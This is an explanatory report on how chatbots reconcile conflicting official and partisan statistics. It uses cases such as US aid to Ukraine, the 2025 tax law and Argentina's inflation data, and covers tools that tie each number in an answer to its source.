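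Researchers sometimes avoid numbers on purpose. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) describes conflicts between written and numerical evidence as "largely unexplored", but its test asks models to choose between two forecasts so that they don't need precise numerical reasoning. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, dropped 44 questions because their sources gave numbers more than 5 percent away from the accepted answer. This suits a test with one right answer per question, but it removes the figures that people dispute.

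Repetition and official-sounding labels probably affect how models choose between statistics too, since neither effect depends on the answer being a word, but the percentages may differ. For example, a preference for government sources can't help a model choose between the Bureau's July and August releases, because both come from the same agency, so the model has to use the date. These tests also can't show how often a model given two official totals would answer with a number in between, because "yes" and "no", or two nationalities, can't be averaged.

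## How should an answer reconcile official and partisan figures?

When a chatbot finds an official figure and a politician's rival figure, it can defer to the agency that publishes the official one, report every serious figure with its source, or judge between the figures by the quality of their methods. Each approach works well for some disputes and badly for others.

### Deferring to the official producer

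A statistical agency usually knows more about its subject than the people who dispute its figures. It can draw on tax records and large surveys that outsiders can't get, and it publishes its methods and corrections. A chatbot has no data of its own to weigh against the agency's. Deferring to the agency also makes the chatbot's answers predictable. Two users with opposite politics get the same number, and a politician can't change the answer by repeating a different one.

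The main objection to always deferring to official figures is that governments sometimes take control of a statistics agency and manipulate its figures, as Argentina's did from 2007. A chatbot that always deferred would repeat those figures.

An official figure can also mislead even if no one falsified it. Germany's government reports that it has given €100 billion in "bilateral aid to Ukraine". In October 2026, researchers at the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, a German research group, broke that total down for an update to their *Ukraine Support Tracker*, a database of government aid. They classed only about €41.7 billion as bilateral aid. Germany had spent another €35.9 billion at home, largely on Ukrainian refugees, and had promised €22 billion in future military aid.

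Deference gives no guidance at all when the rival figures both come from official bodies, as in a war between two governments.

### Reporting every serious figure with its source

A reader who sees all the figures side by side, each with its source, can decide which to trust. Listing them also protects the reader if the official agency has been captured, because independent estimates appear next to its figure. The model's task is easier too, since it has to copy and attribute the numbers correctly but doesn't have to decide which is right. Sometimes a list is the right answer, as with gross and net government debt.

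The objection to this policy is that it creates false balance. If a chatbot says that estimates of US aid to Ukraine range from $127 billion to $350 billion, many readers will conclude that the truth lies somewhere in the middle and that both numbers rest on comparable work. The accounts below show that both conclusions are wrong. The policy also rewards repetition, since a politician can get a number onto the list by saying it often enough.

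The word "serious" is supposed to prevent this. But someone has to decide which figures are serious, which is hard without looking at how people produced them.

### Judging by the quality of the methods

A model can compare methods without deciding who is honest. It can apply the same checks to a ministry, a think tank or a president: what the source counted, whether outsiders could repeat the calculation, and how accurate its earlier estimates were.

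In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office released 51 data files, published computer code from its models, reported on the accuracy of its past debt and deficit projections, and compared its economic forecasts with those of other organizations. Someone who thinks an estimate is wrong can use this material to look for the mistake, which isn't possible when a source publishes only a total. The material doesn't prove that any particular estimate is right.

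Having a model judge between official and partisan figures raises three concerns. Millions of people may ask the same model the same question, so one bad judgment would reach many of them. The company that trains the model may also depend on a government whose figures the model is judging. And models judged the quality of sources poorly in the experiments with conflicting documents.

This is a good reason not to let a model just declare which figure is right. It is a weaker objection to an answer that shows the comparison, because the reader can then check it. Many disputes also don't require the model to choose between the figures, because they measure different things and the gap closes once they are put on the same basis.

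### A procedure

The following order uses all three policies but leaves judgment until the end.

1. Restate the quantity that the question asks for, in words precise enough to rule some figures out.
2. Align the definitions. Work out what each figure includes and what it leaves out.
3. Align the dates, meaning both the reference period and the vintage.
4. Convert the units, including currencies, and give the exchange rate if it matters.
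5. See whether the gap has closed. If it has, explain why the figures differed and go to step 7.
6. If a gap remains, compare the methods. The official figure keeps its default standing unless there is specific evidence against it.
7. Say which figure fits the question, and mention any other figure that the user has probably seen.

If a model compared methods before checking whether the official and partisan figures answer the same question, it would often reject a good figure, because it would treat correct answers to different questions as conflicting.

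In step 5, a model may invent a difference in definitions, as one did with the *Prison Break* dates, so it should base every adjustment on a published number. Saying only that two totals "may use different definitions" doesn't reconcile them.

### US aid to Ukraine

At a defense forum on December 4, 2026, President Trump said that Joe Biden had given Ukraine $350 billion in weapons and money, according to News Made Clear's *How much aid did Ukraine receive under Biden?* (2026). The Kyiv Independent traces the claim to a news conference on February 19, 2025. Trump's wording has varied. In August 2025 he said the total was over $300 billion and could be $350 billion. In October 2026 he used the $350 billion figure for aid to both Ukraine and Europe, according to UNN's *Трамп вновь заявил, что США ничего не получили за 350 миллиардов долларов* (2026).

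"Gave Ukraine" most naturally means the value of the money, weapons and other help that the US government sent to Ukraine. People often confuse this with how much the war has cost the US government. Official accounts are a better measure of that cost than of the value of the help.

Those accounts come from the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve, an oversight office that reports to Congress every quarter. Operation Atlantic Resolve is the US military operation in Europe through which the Pentagon supports Ukraine and deters Russia. The table combines the totals News Made Clear gives for the end of 2024 with those in the inspector general's *Operation Atlantic Resolve Including U.S. Government Activities Related to Ukraine* (2026). Both columns start in February 2022.

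| Stage | Through December 2024 | Through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriated or otherwise made available | $182.75 billion | $196.43 billion |
| Obligated | $140.47 billion | $180.91 billion |
| Disbursed | $83.43 billion | $121.16 billion |

The first row corresponds to budget authority and the last to outlays. Each row includes the money in the row below it, so adding them would count the same dollars two or three times. News reports sometimes separate the amounts instead. In February 2025, Good Morning America reported that $83 billion had gone out and "another $57 billion" was obligated. That $57 billion is the $140 billion minus the payments. A chatbot that added the $140 billion from one page to the $83 billion from another would get $223 billion.

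The choice of date also depends on the question. Biden left office in January 2025, so an answer about what his government did should use the earlier column. Agencies had paid out nearly $38 billion more by June 2026, mostly from money that Congress approved while he was president. The amounts approved and paid under Biden differ by about $100 billion.

Vesti.az's newer report, *Около 65 млрд долларов из выделенной США помощи Украине остаются неиспользованными* (2026), puts the total made available through September 2026 at $198.59 billion, and its headline describes about $65 billion of that as unused. The comparable amount in June was about $70 billion, of which agencies had already committed nearly $60 billion, so most of the "unused" money was probably owed on existing commitments.

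### Why the Kiel Institute's total is lower

The Kiel Institute puts total US aid to Ukraine at about $127 billion, according to Masters's *Here's How Much Aid the United States Has Sent Ukraine*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. That is $69 billion less than the inspector general's total, largely because the two count different things. According to its notes, the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* (2024) counts only what governments send into Ukraine. The inspector general also counts US troops in Europe, new weapons to refill American stockpiles, and aid to neighboring countries.

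The tables from the Special Inspector General make it possible to check whether scope explains the whole gap. All amounts run through June 2026.

| Step | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Total made available | 196.43 |
| Minus US military support, mainly for forces in Europe | −51.08 |
| Minus replacing US weapons stocks | −45.78 |
| Minus aid to other countries | −7.68 |
| Minus money from NATO allies and partners | −4.80 |
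| Minus agencies' operations | −3.80 |
| Minus money not assigned to a country | −1.39 |
| Appropriated for Ukraine itself | 81.90 |
| Plus weapons sent from US stocks | +28.34 |
| Plus the US loan backed by Russian assets | +20.00 |
| Comparable total | 130.24 |

For weapons, the table removes the cost of replacements and adds the value of what Ukraine got. Presidents can send Ukraine weapons that the Pentagon already owns without a new appropriation, but buying replacements requires one. Congress raised the limit on these transfers to a combined $33.3 billion for fiscal years 2022 to 2024. About $5 billion of that authority remains, so the government has used about $28.3 billion.

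The $20 billion loan went out in late 2024. Earnings on frozen Russian assets are supposed to repay it, and the $196.43 billion includes only the cost of guaranteeing it, about half a billion dollars. Kiel's researchers presumably count the loan, because without it the comparable total would be about $110 billion, well short of their $127 billion.

Including the loan leaves a gap of about $3 billion, small enough that exchange rates or rounding could explain it, so the two totals are compatible. But the $130.24 billion is only a check, and a chatbot shouldn't report it as an estimate of aid, because no one has published it as an estimate.

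Kiel's figure also includes aid that has not yet been delivered. *Ukraine Support Tracker* (Bomprezzi, Kharitonov and Trebesch, 2024) defines an "allocation" as aid that a government has delivered or earmarked for delivery, and a "commitment" as a broader promise that may take years to become specific. Where a government doesn't report the value of its donated goods, the researchers use market prices and lean toward the high end, for instance by using the price of new equipment when the donated items are probably used. Low valuations of weapons therefore don't explain why Kiel's total is lower.

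The choice between commitments and allocations can reverse a political argument. Trump has said that the United States gave far more than Europe. Kiel's researchers found the United States ahead from the start of the war when they counted commitments, but Europe ahead from the start when they counted allocations. By April 2024, Europe had allocated €102 billion and the United States €74 billion.

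Other differences come from currency. *Trump Repeats False Ukraine Aid Claim*, a FactCheck.org article from August 2025, converts Kiel's US total of €114.6 billion to about $133 billion. Six months earlier, The Kyiv Independent had given $119.8 billion. The United States approved no major aid in between, so most of the $13 billion increase probably came from a stronger euro. Euromaidan Press' *What does $350 billion in Ukraine aid look like?* cites Kiel for a total of "$114 billion", which looks like the euro figure mislabeled as dollars.

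### Whether anything adds up to $350 billion

The inspector general's report contains one more item that a critic of the aid could fairly raise. The Pentagon says that it would need another $38.4 billion to finish replacing the weapons it sent. Adding that and the loan to everything Congress has made available gives:

196.43 + 20 + 38.4 ≈ 255

This count of the war's cost to the US government is generous, because it includes spending on American troops, money that NATO allies provided, a loan that Russian assets should repay, and purchases that Congress hasn't funded. It is still $95 billion less than Trump's figure.

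In August 2025 a White House official gave FactCheck.org an explanation. The $350 billion included indirect costs to the US economy: more than $93 billion from inflation, over $16 billion in lost trade revenue and about $7 billion from dearer fertilizer. At the time, Congress had made about $187 billion available. Adding the loan and these costs gives:

187 + 20 + 93 + 16 + 7 = 323

That leaves $27 billion unexplained, though the official may not have listed every cost. More importantly, higher grocery bills in Ohio are not "weapons and money" given to Ukraine, so the figure fails at step 2 of the procedure, before any question of method comes up.

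The White House figure's method is also poor. The White House multiplied an estimate of what inflation had cost each family by the number of US households. Mark Cancian, a defense analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pointed out that this counts all the inflation from 2021 to 2023 as a cost of the war, even though Russia didn't invade until February 2022. He thought the lost trade revenue was plausible but called the rest "laughable".

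A search could still turn up numbers that seem to support Trump. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking organization, cites a Kiel estimate that the United States and Europe had together committed about €366 billion ($383 billion) by early 2025, with only about a third coming from the United States. A chatbot that mistook the combined total for the American share could report that Trump's figure of $350 billion is roughly right.

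Even the reconciled figures don't show how much aid has reached Ukraine. The United States had committed more than $68.2 billion in military aid through June 2026, but the value delivered may be lower and isn't public, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon estimates that deliveries by August 2026 amounted to 57.3 percent of the money in the largest fund that buys new weapons for Ukraine. Euromaidan Press reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has said Ukraine received $98.5 billion. Zelenskyy has an interest in giving a low number, but a total for aid received should be lower than one that also counts aid still on its way.

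If someone asks in December 2026 whether Biden gave Ukraine $350 billion, a good answer would be no. By the end of 2024, Congress had made about $183 billion available for Ukraine and the wider response to the war, and agencies had paid out about $83 billion of it. Those totals include spending on US troops in Europe and replacement weapons for the Pentagon, but leave out a separate $20 billion loan. The Kiel Institute, which counts only aid to Ukraine itself, put the US total at about $119 billion in early 2025. The answer should also mention that the White House has said its $350 billion figure includes indirect costs such as inflation. Users, including those who think such costs should count, can then see where the number came from.

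### The cost of the 2025 tax law

The dispute over the tax and spending law that Trump signed on July 4, 2025 is harder to settle by deferring to the official source, because the same office published both main figures.

Congress had cut taxes in 2017, but most of the cuts for individuals were due to expire at the end of 2025. The new law made most of them permanent, added further cuts, and reduced spending on programs such as Medicaid. In late June 2025, the Congressional Budget Office measured the Senate's draft against both its usual current-law baseline and a current-policy baseline that Senate Republicans had chosen.

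| Baseline | What it assumes about the expiring tax cuts | Effect on deficits, 2025–2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | They end on schedule | Increase of about $3.3 trillion |
| Current policy | They continue | Decrease of about $0.5 trillion |

A supporter of the bill could quote a real Congressional Budget Office estimate that it would shrink deficits, and an opponent could quote another real estimate from the same office that it would increase them.

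Steps 1 to 5 close the whole gap. The deficits that the country would actually run if the bill passed are the same in both rows, and only the starting point differs. If L is the total deficit under the current-law baseline and P is the total under the current-policy one, then in trillions of dollars:

L + 3.3 = P − 0.5

P − L = 3.8

The $3.8 trillion is roughly the cost of continuing the expiring tax cuts. The bill's estimated cost includes that amount under the current-law baseline but not under the current-policy baseline, which already assumes the cuts will continue.

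Which estimate fits depends on the question. Someone who asks how much the law will add to the national debt probably wants to compare the country with the law and without it. Without it, the tax cuts would have ended, so the current-law estimate fits. For the final version of the law, that estimate is $3.4 trillion over ten years before interest on the extra debt, because revenue falls by $4.5 trillion and spending falls by $1.1 trillion. Someone who asks whether households will pay less tax than they did in 2025 is comparing the law with current policy, and much of the law's cost comes from keeping tax rates where they were.

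Two reasonable arguments support using current policy more widely. Few people expected Congress to let taxes rise for most households in 2026. Budget law also requires the Congressional Budget Office to assume that many large spending programs will continue after they formally expire, so treating tax cuts differently can look inconsistent.

The history of these tax cuts is a strong argument against using current policy as the baseline. Congress's estimators put the cost of the 2017 law at about $1.5 trillion over ten years, and the expiry dates kept that figure down. If extending the cuts then counts as free, no estimate ever includes the cost of the later years. For a question about debt, current law is the better default baseline, as long as the answer names it.

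The two sides still disagree about how to estimate the law's effect on economic growth. The White House expected the law to speed up growth enough to offset much of its cost. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that economic effects would raise the cost of the earlier House version from $2.4 trillion to $2.8 trillion, because higher interest rates on government debt would outweigh the gain from growth. In February 2026, it published a working paper explaining how it estimated the final law's effects on the economy. A critic can therefore dispute a particular assumption, and a chatbot can name the assumption on which the two sides differ.

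### When an official figure should lose its default standing

In January 2007, Argentina's government removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at INDEC, the national statistics institute. For most of the next nine years, INDEC reported inflation far below other sources' estimates. In 2010, the official rate was about 11 percent, while private economists estimated about 25 percent.

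A gap like that doesn't prove manipulation, because private economists can be partisan and their samples were much smaller than INDEC's. The case for manipulation became convincing because several kinds of evidence supported it.

The most useful evidence came from testing the independent method of measuring inflation in several countries. In *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), the economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. Inflation calculated from these prices roughly matched the official rate in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina it was nearly three times the official rate. Supermarket prices leave out rent, transport and much else, but that was true in all five countries, so if the method had been at fault, it should have failed in the other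 four as well.

Statistics offices run by some of Argentina's provinces also reported much higher inflation than INDEC did. In 2011 the government began fining private consultancies that published their own estimates, and opposition members of Congress started releasing an average of those estimates to protect the firms. In 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina for failing to fix its data, the first time it had censured any country. After a change of government in December 2015, INDEC suspended its price index and rebuilt it. INDEC has since told users to treat the figures it published between January 2007 and December 2015 with reservations.

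An official figure should stop being the default when there is both evidence of interference in how the agency produces it and a pattern of independent measures that work elsewhere consistently differing from it in the same direction. No single item on the preceding list would justify dropping the figure. A political firing can happen without any sign that the data are false, as at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025, and rival estimates exist for almost everything.

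A false inflation rate gets easier to detect over time because the error compounds. Over five years, inflation of 11 percent a year raises prices by 69 percent, while 25 percent a year roughly triples them. People can use old receipts and wage contracts to check which is closer to the truth.

A chatbot should reduce its reliance on an official figure gradually. Early in 2007, it would have had little more evidence than a suspicious dismissal, and it should have given the official rate and mentioned the dismissal. Once the provincial and private estimates had differed from the official rate for a year or two, it should have reported them alongside it. By 2013 it should have led with the independent estimates and explained why.

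An agency should also lose standing only for the series and years in question. The International Monetary Fund lifted its censure of Argentina in November 2016, and distrust of INDEC's 2010 inflation rate is no reason to reject the one it publishes today. A good answer to a question about Argentine inflation in 2010 gives the independent estimates of around 25 percent, the official figure of about 11 percent, and INDEC's own advice to treat its figures from that period with caution.

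### What developers and the US government ask of models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and the US government has set principles for the models it buys. These texts offer general principles for contested facts but no procedure for numbers.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which has since been revised, told models to take an objective point of view by default. On topics with several perspectives, they were to describe the significant ones fairly and give more attention to those with better evidence. This is close to reporting every serious figure, with a safeguard against false balance. Under that rule, an answer about Ukraine could mention the $350 billion figure but shouldn't give it the same weight as audited accounts.

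The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says the model should offer balanced information on truly contested questions and generally keep its own political opinions to itself. It also warns against "false balance" and says the model should speak plainly where the evidence is clear. It goes further than OpenAI's 2025 text on official sources, saying that Claude's confidence in a claim should follow the evidence even when that puts it at odds with government bodies. This would have allowed a model to reject INDEC's inflation rate. It also leaves the model to judge official sources, so much depends on whether it can tell a politically captured agency from one that has merely published an unpopular number.

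The US principles come from *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order Trump signed in July 2025. The truth-seeking principle requires models to be accurate and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

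That wording does not require a model to defer to the government's figures. An answer that uses the inspector general's tables to correct the $350 billion claim should satisfy both principles, since it relies on public accounts and would be the same no matter who made the claim. But the administration that applies the principles also made the claim, and a company that wants federal contracts may worry about how officials will react. Showing the calculation gives the company some protection, because an official who objects would have to say which line is wrong.

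The tax law shows a gap in all of these rules. A model could tell one user that the Senate's draft would add $3.3 trillion to deficits and another that it would cut them by $0.5 trillion. Each answer would accurately report an official estimate, and neither would contain an opinion. To prevent this, a rule would have to require the model to always name the baseline and to choose it based on the user's question, regardless of the user's politics.

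## How can each number in an answer be tied to its source?

A reader can check a chatbot's figure only if the answer shows where the figure came from. Developers have two main ways to tie a figure to its source. The model can turn the question into a database query, and software then puts the published value into the answer unchanged. Alternatively, the model can write its answer from documents, and a person or program then checks each number against the passage or table cell cited for it.

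The IMF's StatGPT queries databases for figures. *Statistical Standards Chat* (IMF, 2025) describes another IMF tool, which uses the IMF's statistical manuals to answer questions about definitions and methods and cites the paragraph behind each answer. This division is sensible because databases store exact values but often include little explanation of what they mean.

### How StatGPT finds a figure

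StatGPT queries databases that follow SDMX, a standard that statistical organizations use to exchange data. In SDMX, a set of codes for things like country and indicator identifies each series.

*CLAUDE.md*, written to guide an AI coding assistant through StatGPT's code, lists the six steps of handling a query such as "Show the unemployment rate in the US over the last 5 years."

1. The system puts the question into a standard form.
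2. It picks out the country and the period.
3. It searches for indicators that match "unemployment rate", by meaning as well as by keyword.
4. It chooses a dataset that contains the indicator.
5. It checks whether that dataset has values for the United States in those years.
6. It runs the query and formats the result.

The fifth step gives the system a basis for reporting that no figure exists, which a model answering from recall lacks. The system can go wrong in the third and fourth steps, because a query for the wrong indicator runs without an error, just as a correct query does.

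StatGPT therefore lets users see how it produced an answer. According to the *GTDC Portal User Guide*, Global Trusted Data Commons' guide to the website where people use StatGPT, the answer comes with a table, a link to the source and a list of processing steps. Users can also open and change the filters the system applied, such as country, indicator and dates.

The guide also has an example of a question that fits two datasets. A user asks for Japan's government debt in 2023, and the system offers either debt figures from the *World Economic Outlook*, which it recommends for a general overview, or "detailed portfolio investment in government debt securities". The user picks the second. The system then asks in which countries Japan holds these investments, so the figures must cover other governments' bonds that Japanese investors own. Someone who wanted to know how much Japan's government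 owes would get an exact official figure for what foreign governments owe to Japanese investors. The system's first question did let the user choose the right dataset, but it used technical terms that many people wouldn't understand and left out the difference between gross and net debt.

StatGPT gives the exact figures that Tebrake and colleagues promise only when it queries a database. It can also search publications and the web, and a figure it takes from a web page could have any of the problems found in ordinary chatbots' figures.

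How often StatGPT picks the right series is less clear. EPAM, which developed it with the IMF, says more than 100 people from statistical organizations evaluated version 2.0 on eight public datasets. Lageweg and colleagues had their models search more than two thousand Dutch tables, which is much harder.

### An MCP call, step by step

People have to visit StatGPT's own website to use it, whereas the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a chatbot they already use reach an outside database. Anthropic created MCP in 2024 and donated it to an offshoot of the nonprofit Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to FedScoop's *Federal officials tap open-source standard to improve GenAI access to public data*. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot have adopted it.

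*Help or Hurdle?* (2025) divides an MCP system into three parts. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude's desktop program. The client is the part of the host that exchanges messages with the server. The server is a separate program that offers the model tools, such as one that looks up values in a database. An agency that already has an API can build an MCP server in front of it.

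*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) reproduces a real exchange with a test server for World Bank data. The question was how much the Philippine economy grew in 2024.

1. The model looked for a matching series and chose "GDP growth (annual %)", which has the code NY.GDP.MKTP.KD.ZG.
2. It wrote a structured request with that code, the country code PHL and the year 2024.
3. The client put the request into MCP's format and sent it to the server. According to *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025), clients also attach details such as an identifier for the request.
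4. The server looked up the series and returned the country, the year and the value, 5.69201612823412.
5. The model read the reply and wrote that growth in 2024 "is projected to be 5.69%".

The number is right, but the model labeled it a projection, and that label was not in the server's reply. A reader could mistake a published statistic for a forecast.

An ordinary MCP connection is weakest at the last step, where the model writes the final sentence and can still change the number or describe it wrongly. Solatorio cites an experiment in which researchers gave a model a document with an altered drug dosage, and the model sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. Such mistakes are probably rare in short replies, since Claude answered about 95 percent of questions correctly using servers built by Mendoza and colleagues.

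Several official bodies now offer Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers or are working on them. The Census Bureau has published one that covers part of its data, and in January 2026 the Government Publishing Office announced one for congressional documents, federal laws and regulations. The World Bank is adopting MCP as a standard way to distribute its data, according to eTrade for all.

Anyone can publish a server, though, and many are poor. For *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected listings from six major online directories and found that more than half of the projects were invalid or of low value. A server with an official-sounding name may also be unofficial. *Open Census MCP Server* is an independent experiment with no connection to the Census Bureau. Its page makes this clear, but a user who sees only the word "Census" in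 a chatbot's list of tools may not know it.

### Google's DataGemma

Google tried two ways of connecting a model to official data before MCP existed. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes training versions of Gemma, Google's family of open models, to use Data Commons. Data Commons is a Google project that gathers public statistics from hundreds of sources, including the United Nations and national census offices. Google released the trained models as DataGemma.

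With the first method, the model wrote an answer from memory and added a short question next to each statistic, such as what share of the world's energy came from renewable sources. Software turned that question into a database query and displayed the result beside the model's number so the reader could compare the two.

The researchers tested this method on 101 questions, nearly all of which called for statistics. The table covers the statistics for which Data Commons returned a value.

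| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics checked | 366 | 114 |
| Data Commons value was right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own value was right | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Both were right | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Both were wrong | 32.5% | 27.2% |

The database values were far more accurate than the model's, but about four in ten were still wrong for the sentence they appeared in. All the values were genuine, but most of the errors arose when Data Commons returned a related statistic, often because it lacked the right one. With the larger model, the model's number was right and the database's wrong in 7 percent of cases (16.7 − 9.7), or about eight of the 114. Replacing the model's numbers automatically would have made those answers worse.

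With the second method, a small model broke the user's question into simpler ones, software fetched a table for each from the Data Commons database, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote the answer from the tables. Almost 99 percent of the numbers in these answers matched the tables. But only 24 to 29 percent of the original questions got an answer with Data Commons figures, mainly because the database lacked the data or the small model wrote the wrong questions.

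Gemini's conclusions from the numbers were less reliable than the numbers themselves. Depending on which small model wrote the queries, 6 to 20 percent of the conclusions were wrong, and another 4 to 22 percent went beyond the data. One wrong conclusion was a list of the top five countries that left one out. In a case that went beyond the data, Gemini took a median age of 35 as a sign that a place had many young professionals and families.

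People unfamiliar with the project compared answers from the first method with answers from the untrained models. They preferred the DataGemma answers 62 percent of the time for the smaller model and 76 percent for the larger one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues think this was partly because people like answers that contain statistics. So many of the inserted values were wrong that these preferences are weak evidence of accuracy, and a footnoted number can persuade readers even when it answers a different question.

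The DataGemma models are now mainly of historical interest. Google has since built an MCP server for Data Commons, which lets developers connect a standard model to the data without first training the model to write queries in a special format. Google's *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* gives the example of a tool that finds which countries depend most on foreign money for health care and so have the most to lose from aid cuts.

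### The federal pilot that reported 100 percent accuracy

*AI Chatbot*, a one-page summary from America's DataHub Consortium, reports "100% accuracy on statistical data return" for a chatbot that combines a language model with a large store of federal statistics. The chatbot was built in a US government pilot for the National Secure Data Service, a federal effort to make government data easier to use.

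"Data return" most likely means that when the tool fetched a figure, the figure it displayed matched the stored one. That would be a useful result, but about what one should expect from any system that copies values from a database. It is also close to the 99 percent that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found when they compared Gemini's numbers with the tables it had received.

A chatbot can score 100 percent on data return and still answer questions incorrectly. For example, a user might ask for the number of people with science degrees and the tool might return the number who work in science. The summary doesn't state how many questions the team asked, which datasets the tool could search or whether anyone checked that it had chosen the right series. The score is therefore not comparable with the much lower scores of chatbots that had to find the data themselves.

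### Citation precision and citation recall

When a model writes from documents, researchers often measure how well its citations support its claims. Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

Suppose a chatbot makes four claims about US job figures.

| Claim | Source cited | Does it support the claim? |
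|---|---|---|
| Employers added 13,000 jobs in May 2025 | February 2026 release | Yes |
| The first estimate for May was 139,000 | June 2025 release | Yes |
| | August 2025 release | No |
| The estimate for June 2025 is now a loss of 20,000 | None | |
| The survey covers about 121,000 businesses and agencies | None | |

Citations support two of the four claims, and two of the three citations support their claims:

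recall = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5

precision = 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67

Precision or recall alone can mislead. If the chatbot dropped the August release, its precision would rise to 1, but half of its claims would still have no source. If it attached every release it had found to every sentence, recall would improve but precision would fall sharply, and a reader would have to search all of those releases to check each number.

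All four claims in the example are true, so neither measure reflects accuracy. A chatbot could also score perfectly on both by faithfully citing the web article that denied the 2025 payroll revisions had happened.

For statistics, it makes sense to count each number as a separate claim. A sentence may contain a total, a percentage change and a date, and a source that supports the total may not mention the change. Some claims need two sources. For example, the statement that the Bureau cut its May estimate from 144,000 to 19,000 may need the July release for the first number and the August release for the second.

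The largest international test of how well chatbots attribute their claims used a broader standard. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. About 31 percent of the answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, and 20 percent had major accuracy problems. So at least 11 percent had a serious sourcing problem but no major accuracy problem.

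Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with less than 25 percent for each of the other products. The test used versions available in mid-2025 and questions about general news, so these rates can't be applied to statistics or to current models. The results still show that links under an answer were a poor guide to whether the sources supported it.

### Checking more than the digits

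Checking every citation by hand takes too long, so developers use software. The software splits an answer into claims, as ConflictScore does, but compares each claim only with the passage or table cell cited for it.

The simplest way to check a number is to search the source for the same digits. This catches invented figures but misses many of the errors that cause trouble with official statistics.

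| Claim in the answer | What the source gives | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| The US had paid out $182.75 billion over Ukraine by the end of 2024 | $182.75 billion made available | Definition |
| US aid to Ukraine was $114.6 billion | €114.6 billion | Unit |
| 258,000 Americans lost their jobs in May and June 2025 | Estimates of job growth revised down by 258,000 | Definition |
| UK GDP grew by 3.7 percent in the last quarter of 1973 | Growth of 3.7 percent since the last quarter of 1972 | Period |

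A search for matching digits would approve all four claims. A useful check has to compare the unit, period, place and definition in the answer with those in the source, and record them. This is hard to automate because a table often puts the unit in a heading and the definition in a footnote several pages away. A checker that receives only the cell can't make these comparisons.

A digit search also rejects some answers that agree with their source. For example, a table in thousands may print 1,300 where the answer gives "1.3 million". The checker needs rules for which differences are acceptable.

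In Solatorio's protocol, the database attaches an identifier to each value it returns, and the model must tag the number with that identifier whenever it uses it. Before the answer appears, a separate program looks up the identifier and compares the number in the answer with the database's value. The reader sees a verification mark if they match and a warning if they don't. A number without an identifier gets no mark. The model can't produce the mark by writing "verified", because the display software ignores such text.

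The operator chooses how closely the numbers must match. One rule demands equality. Others allow rounding, or different scales such as thousands and millions. The loosest allows an approximate number if the sentence includes a word like "about":

|displayed value − published value| ≤ the larger of δ and ρ × |published value|

Here δ is a fixed margin and ρ is a proportional one. With a published value of 5.7, a δ of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.02, the allowed margin is 0.114, the larger of 0.1 and 0.02 × 5.7. "About 5.8 percent" would pass and "about 6 percent" would fail.

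Whether an answer counts as an error can depend on the rule used to check it. Solatorio introduces the problem with a model that gives Philippine growth as 6 percent when the official figure is 5.7, and later shows that 6 would pass if the operator allowed rounding to whole numbers. In the MCP exchange, the rule required an exact match, so the program put a warning on 5.69 when the database held 5.69201612823412. No ordinary reader would want that warning, and people who see many like it may start to ignore them.

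The word "projected" did not trigger a warning, because the rules compare only the number and its unit. If a model wrote that Indonesia's economy had grown by 5.7 percent and attached the Philippine identifier, the number would pass. The protocol partly guards against this, since the display can show details from the database record when a reader hovers over the mark. Printing the country, year and series name beside the number would be safer, because few people hover over every figure.

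The protocol also depends on the model to attach identifiers. Solatorio reports that this went reasonably well in early experiments but needs more testing.

### Why calculations should run as code

Many answers contain numbers that no source published. If a chatbot reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of May 2025 job growth by 125,000 between July and August, that number is the difference between the two estimates, 144,000 and 19,000. A link to either release wouldn't support it. Solatorio's protocol doesn't yet cover calculated values, though the paper proposes checking them by repeating the calculation on verified inputs.

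Tying each number to its source is much easier if the model writes a short program and runs it. The program records its inputs and each step of the calculation, so a reader or another program can rerun it and get the same result. Using a program also removes arithmetic errors, which affected perhaps one in 15 of the calculations that Zhao and colleagues rechecked.

Code matters more when the answer has to come from survey records. Suppose a survey has four respondents. One has no health insurance and represents 200 people. The other three are insured and represent 50, 50 and 100 people. One respondent in four is uninsured, but the estimated share of the population is:

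200 ÷ (200 + 50 + 50 + 100) = 0.5

A real survey has too many records for a model to do this by reasoning alone. On Mathematica's 35 questions about the American Community Survey, models that only reasoned about the answer made large errors, and models that wrote and ran Python code were substantially more accurate.

The comparison gives limited evidence about arithmetic because the reasoning-only runs served mainly to check whether the models already knew the answers from training. The improvement therefore combines the benefit of having the data with the benefit of running code. The gains were clearest on descriptive questions. On questions about cause and effect, results varied considerably between models, presumably because running code doesn't help a model that has chosen an unsuitable method.

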